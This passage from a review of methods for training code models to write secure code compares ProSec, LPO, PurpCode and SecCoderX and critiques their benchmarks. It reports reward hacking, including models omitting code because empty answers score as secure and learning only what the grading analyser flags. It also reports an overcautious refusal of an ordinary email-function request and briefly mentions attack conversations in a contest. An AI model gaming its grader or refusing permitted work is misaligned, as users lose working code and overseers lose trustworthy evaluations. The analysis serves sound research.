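A smaller experiment shows that the security figure can be misleading by itself. When Xu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the ordinary pairs, just 6% of the trained model's programs had detectable flaws, but the model solved only 15% of the general coding exercises, compared with about 43% before training. When they kept 70% of the pairs, the model solved 45% of the exercises, and 26% of its programs had detectable flaws.

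### Training on the lines that differ

A secure program and an insecure one may differ by only a few tokens. Ordinary preference training averages over the whole program, so those tokens have little influence. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduces Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), which applies the preference only where the two programs differ.

The training data consists of 9,987 Python examples written by GPT-4o, covering 431 types of flaw. Each has a request, an insecure program, a secure program and an explanation of the difference. The static analysis tools CodeQL and Bandit found problems in 37% of the supposedly secure programs. One round of revision by GPT-4o reduced this to 13%. Two more rounds reduced it to 9% but made the code needlessly complicated, and a model trained on that code did worse on both security and general coding.

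The model first learns to imitate the explanations and the secure programs. LPO then compares the two programs in each pair:

Δ = (β / length of secure answer) × Σ *m* · log P(token in secure answer) − (β / length of insecure answer) × Σ *m* · log P(token in insecure answer)

loss = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α × Σ (1 − *m*) · log P(token in secure answer)

As in SafeCoder, the mask *m* is 1 for tokens that differ and 0 for the rest. If two versions of the invoice endpoint differed only in the ownership check, the mask would select `AND owner_id = ?` and `current_user.id`. Δ measures how much more likely the model is to produce the secure tokens than the insecure ones, β sets the scale, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is small once Δ is well above the margin γ. The last term, which has a small weight α of 0.05, trains the model to keep imitating the rest of the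 secure answer, including the explanation.

The researchers removed one component at a time to see what each contributed. These are the results for StarCoder2-7B, as percentages:

| Version | Programs with a detected flaw | General coding exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 33.2 |
| After imitation only | 31.6 | 38.2 |
| Full LPO | 11.4 | 38.9 |
| LPO applied to every token | 32.0 | 38.3 |
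| LPO without the last term | 8.0 | 27.4 |
| LPO without explanations | 12.2 | 18.8 |

Most of the security gain over imitation comes from the mask. When the last term is removed, the model writes even fewer flaws but solves far fewer exercises, much as ProSec did when trained with too few ordinary pairs.

The imitation stage made all four models in the study better at general coding, and LPO then reversed some of that gain. Comparing the finished models only with the originals misses this loss. On a second coding test, all four solved fewer exercises after LPO than after imitation alone, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Mistral-7B lost more on the first test, where its score rose from 27% to 37% after imitation and then fell to 29% after LPO.

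### Reasoning from security rules

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) teach a model to think through security rules before it writes code. In the first stage, the model gets a request together with the relevant rules. For a request to load a YAML settings file, a rule might tell it to use `yaml.safe_load` instead of `yaml.load`, which can run code hidden in the file. The researchers keep the answers that pass their checks, remove the detailed rules from the requests, and fine-tune the model on what remains, so it has to learn to recall the rules by itself.

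The second stage is reinforcement learning on security tasks, ordinary programming, questions about security and requests for help with attacks. At first, the model learned to leave out code, because an answer with no code is never insecure. Liu and colleagues therefore gave a reward of 1 for secure code, 0 for flawed code and 0.8 for a refusal without code.

The 0.8 reward for refusing still gives the model an incentive to refuse difficult tasks. If it has a 70% chance of writing secure code, attempting the task earns only 0.7 on average. Other parts of the training discourage unnecessary refusals, and the finished model rarely refused harmless requests in tests, but it can still be too strict. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that sends an email and says to leave out security measures, and the model refuses. That would be unhelpful if the function were for a private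 script.

The researchers compared PurpCode with SafeCoder and ProSec by applying all three to the same 14-billion-parameter model. The table gives percentages.

| Test | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec: no flaw detected | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 98.4 |
| CWEval in Python: working and secure | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| HumanEval+: exercises solved | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
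| XSCode: harmless request answered with secure code | 83.9 | 51.1 | 96.3 | 97.3 |

PurpCode made a very large gain on CodeLMSec, which uses CodeQL to look for flaws, but gained only 4 points on CWEval, which runs the code to check both function and security. A high CodeLMSec score doesn't show that the code is useful, because SafeCoder did almost as well on that test while losing much of its ability to program. All the CWEval scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests that the test has 25 tasks and that PurpCode solved one more than the original model did. ProSec's lead over PurpCode would also be a single task.

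PurpCode's developers won the defenders' prize in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a 2025 contest in which five university teams built coding models and five others attacked them. In each of three tournaments, an attacking team could probe a model in 200 conversations and then submit up to 200 more that tried to make it misbehave. Each conversation had at most five turns.

Liu and colleagues later replayed 1,000 of the attacks on a larger version of PurpCode, which avoided detectable flaws in 78% of them, compared with 57% for Claude Sonnet 4. The attackers had designed these conversations to defeat PurpCode, which makes its lead more impressive. But they were deliberately trying to get bad code. A model could resist every attack and still leave out the ownership check for the programmer with the invoice app, who wants good code but doesn't know what to ask for.

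### Rewarding secure code that still resembles the original

SecCoderX uses reinforcement learning without functional tests, so nobody has to write them. Its developers took vulnerable code from real projects and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate ideas for other projects that might need similar code. They then instructed Gemini to write tasks in which a programmer could easily make the same mistake, without hinting at the flaw. This produced about 24,000 tasks covering 24 types of flaw in five programming languages. Some tasks still state the protection they need, including one of the three published examples, which asks for a check that a file path stays inside the intended folder.

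A reward model with 8 billion parameters examines each answer for the flaw that the task was meant to provoke. The total reward is:

*r* = *r*_format + *r*_vul + *r*_len + *r*_vul × *r*_len × (1 + *r*_ast)

- ***r*_format** is 1 if the answer marks its code in the expected way, and 0 otherwise.
- ***r*_vul** is 2 if the reward model finds no vulnerability, and 0 otherwise.
- ***r*_len** compares the number of lines with the answer that the model gave before this training. It is 1 if the new answer is between 30% shorter and 50% longer, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if the difference is greater.
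- ***r*_ast** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the code's structure matches that earlier answer, ignoring names.

The product at the end rewards security only if the program stays close to its original size. An empty answer has no vulnerabilities, but its length penalty outweighs the security reward.

The invoice example shows what else this formula encourages. Suppose the model originally wrote Answer A, which has seven lines, and the reward model judges every new answer correctly:

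| New answer | *r*_vul | *r*_len | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A again | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Answer A with a safe query that checks the owner | 2 | 1 | 6 to 8 |
| No code | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Answer B | 2 | −2 | −7 to −3 |

Answer B has twelve lines, 71% more than Answer A, so it scores lower than Answer A, which leaks invoices. The formula favours a compact fix inside the database query. That may be a good result here, but some protections need more lines. The problem mostly affects short functions, because five extra lines in a hundred-line program would not lower the score.

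The reward model is also unreliable. Across four tests of vulnerability detection, it caught 81% of the flawed programs on average, but only 59% of its warnings were correct. On one test, PrimeVul, half of its warnings were wrong. If half of the programs in that test are vulnerable, as in its usual paired form, the model flags fixed programs about as often as flawed ones. It still helps overall, since removing its signal from training lowered the share of secure code by 6 points.

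The SecCoderX paper reports an Effective Safety Rate, which resembles the secure-and-correct rate but gives partial credit to secure programs that pass only some functional tests. A secure program that passes 60% of its tests counts as 0.6, and an insecure program counts as 0. SecCoderX raised the average rate across two benchmarks from 20.0% to 21.9% for CodeLlama-7B, from 28.4% to 31.9% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 32.5% to 35.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The "10%" improvement in the abstract is relative to the starting rate.

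Not all parts of the formula work as intended. The length component is meant to preserve function, but removing it made the code less secure and no less functional. Removing the structural comparison lowered the function score by 5.6 points but made the code slightly more secure, and the combined rate rose by half a point.

Another approach leaves the coding model unchanged and filters its output as it writes. *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to score the security of each block of code given the blocks before it. The coding model generates several continuations, and the system favours those with higher scores. Yu and colleagues report safer code with no loss on general coding tests. Generating the extra candidates takes more computing power, and without the filter the model's code would be as insecure as before.

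### Why the reported costs differ

Xu and colleagues found that ProSec did no harm to a model's coding ability, while SecCoderX's developers found that it did a great deal. Their results for CodeLlama-7B show how both can be right:

| Test | Original | With ProSec | With SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+: solved on the first attempt | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| HumanEval+: solved within ten attempts | 57.3% | 34.8% | 59.2% |
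| CyberSecEval: no flaw detected | 64.5% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| CyberSecEval: function score | 36.3% | 13.9% | 38.6% |
| CyberSecEval: Effective Safety Rate | 21.0% | 9.6% | 25.8% |
| CWEval: Effective Safety Rate | 19.0% | 13.6% | 18.1% |

Xu and colleagues measured coding ability by first attempts at general exercises, and ProSec made no difference on that measure here either. But on the security-related tasks, the function score fell by more than half. The model also solved fewer exercises within ten attempts, which suggests that its answers had become more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

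CyberSecEval has no functional tests, so SecCoderX's developers had Gemini 2.5 Flash score how well each program performed its task. They checked 50 of its judgements by hand and found most correct. On CWEval, which does run the code, ProSec also lowered the combined rate, but by less. SecCoderX's results were weaker there too, with a one-point loss on CodeLlama.

But PurpCode also used CWEval and found that ProSec raised the share of working, secure programs from 48% to 56%. It tested a larger model and used only the Python tasks, and one of ProSec's developers helped set up the method. SecCoderX had to recreate ProSec for its largest model, and it used training examples made for CodeLlama. That removes one of ProSec's main features, that each model learns from its own mistakes. How much ProSec harms a model's code therefore seems to depend on the model and the setup, and the figure for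 the larger Qwen model may overstate the harm.

### When the same tool trains and grades

The same static analyser may help choose the training examples and grade the finished model. The model could then learn to avoid whatever the analyser flags but still write code with other flaws.

| Method | Judge of security in training | Judge of security in testing | Function tested on the same tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
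| ProSec | Analyser from CyberSecEval's developers | CyberSecEval | No |
| LPO | CodeQL and Bandit | CodeQL and Bandit | No |
| PurpCode | CodeGuru | CodeGuru, CodeQL and CWEval | Only in CWEval |
| SecCoderX | Trained reward model | CyberSecEval and CWEval | Yes |

The overlap is greatest for LPO, and many of its flaw descriptions also came from the documentation for CodeQL and Bandit. Its drop from 56% to 11% is therefore the figure that most needs an independent check.

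The overlap can't explain every gain. In PurpCode's tests on CyberSecEval, ProSec raised the share of secure programs from 65% to 76%, and the grading was done with Amazon's analyser CodeGuru, which had no part in ProSec's training. PurpCode was trained with CodeGuru and improved greatly when graded with CodeQL. These models have learned something that more than one analyser can detect, but analysers also miss some of the same flaws. For example, none can reliably detect code that lets one user open another user's invoice.

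In *Position*, a paper for a symposium of the AI society AAAI, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue that the reported gains may be more fragile than they appear. They discuss SafeCoder and four other methods, but none of the newer ones in the table. In one of their examples, a program unpacks a login token with a Python function that can run code hidden in the token. CodeQL found no vulnerability in the program, but Bandit and GPT-4o both flagged it. They also cite an experiment with SVEN, a method that steers a model with a learned prefix. About 72% of the programs generated with SVEN were secure, but only 29% were both secure and working.

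Much of *Position* is hypothesis, but the same researchers had already published larger tests in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026). They had a SafeCoder model attempt 67 Python tasks ten times each. CodeQL found no flaw in 65% of the attempts, but only 3% passed the tests for both function and security. For PromSec, which repairs code by repeatedly rewriting the prompt, the figures were 98.5% and 13%.

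These results show that a clean report from an analyser is a poor substitute for running the code. We can't tell from them whether the security training broke the code, because Tessa and colleagues didn't test the original models on the same tasks, and small models from 2023 fail many programming tasks anyway. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The researchers report that only 3% of SafeCoder's attempts passed the tests, but that 10% passed every check, including those tests.

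They also found that the security gains depend on the wording of the request, though the effect was small for SafeCoder. Rewriting comments as a beginner's questions lowered its share of secure programs from 89% to 86%. Reversing security advice, for example by changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", lowered it to 81%. A model that writes less secure code after that reversal may simply be following instructions.

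### New flaws and larger programs

LPO's developers tested whether its benefits extend to types of flaw that the model hasn't trained on. They trained StarCoder2 again after removing from the training data every type of flaw that appears in two of their benchmarks. On one of those benchmarks, 17% of its programs had a detected flaw, compared with 11% after the full training and 56% for the original model. SafeCoder, by contrast, barely helped with unseen types of flaw.

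One possible reason is that LPO's data covers far more types of flaw than SafeCoder's. The CWE catalogue also has many overlapping entries, so removing one from the data can leave examples of very similar flaws. The same two analysers still did the grading, so the model may have learned a general style that they rarely flag. The researchers published no function scores for this version, so it is unclear how much of its code worked.

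None of the four newer methods has been tested on a benchmark like BaxBench or SusVibes, in which a model writes a whole backend or adds a feature to a real project. The LPO paper describes its own benchmarks as small and easy. A model can often make a short function safe by replacing one call with another, but in a larger project it may first have to find out which records are private and which existing function checks permission.

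Few of the tests measure purely unprompted behaviour either. In PurpCode's main comparison, every model received a general safety instruction. LPO trains its models to write about possible flaws before they write any code, so in effect every request includes a security review. That could be a good way to produce secure defaults, but the model would also do the review for tasks that hardly need one, such as a script that renames photographs.

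Rewards from tests that attack the running code would avoid several of these problems. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, adding security tests to the reward kept most of the largest model's database programs both working and secure. The same approach could teach the ownership check if it included a second-customer test and a large enough security reward. The obstacle is again the effort of writing the tests. A reward model like those Paul and colleagues trained for *Themis* could cover more tasks, but less reliably.

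### Teaching the reason for a protection

A developer can't list every rule that every app will need, but it can teach a model why protections matter and hope that the model works out the rest. Some evidence for this approach comes from a different kind of training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the score, but not the results of separate audits.

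By analogy, a model trained on a thousand examples of SQL injection might learn to avoid SQL injection and little else. A model that had learned why strangers shouldn't see a customer's records might add an ownership check to a kind of app it had never seen. But Jack Lindsey cautions in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and says that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both publications are about how models behave, not how secure their code is.

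Researchers could test the idea on code by training three copies of the same model. They would train one on pairs of flawed and fixed programs, another on explanations of why software should refuse access unless a rule allows it, and the third on both. None of the training data would include an ownership check. The researchers would then ask each copy for the invoice endpoint and the photograph script, to see whether it adds an ownership check only to the endpoint, where it belongs.

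PurpCode's results suggest that explanations may not be enough without practice. On CodeLMSec, the share of the model's programs with no detected flaw rose from 40% to 55% after it learned the rules, then to 98% after reinforcement learning. But most of PurpCode's rules are about particular flaws, so these results don't show how well teaching a broader principle would work.
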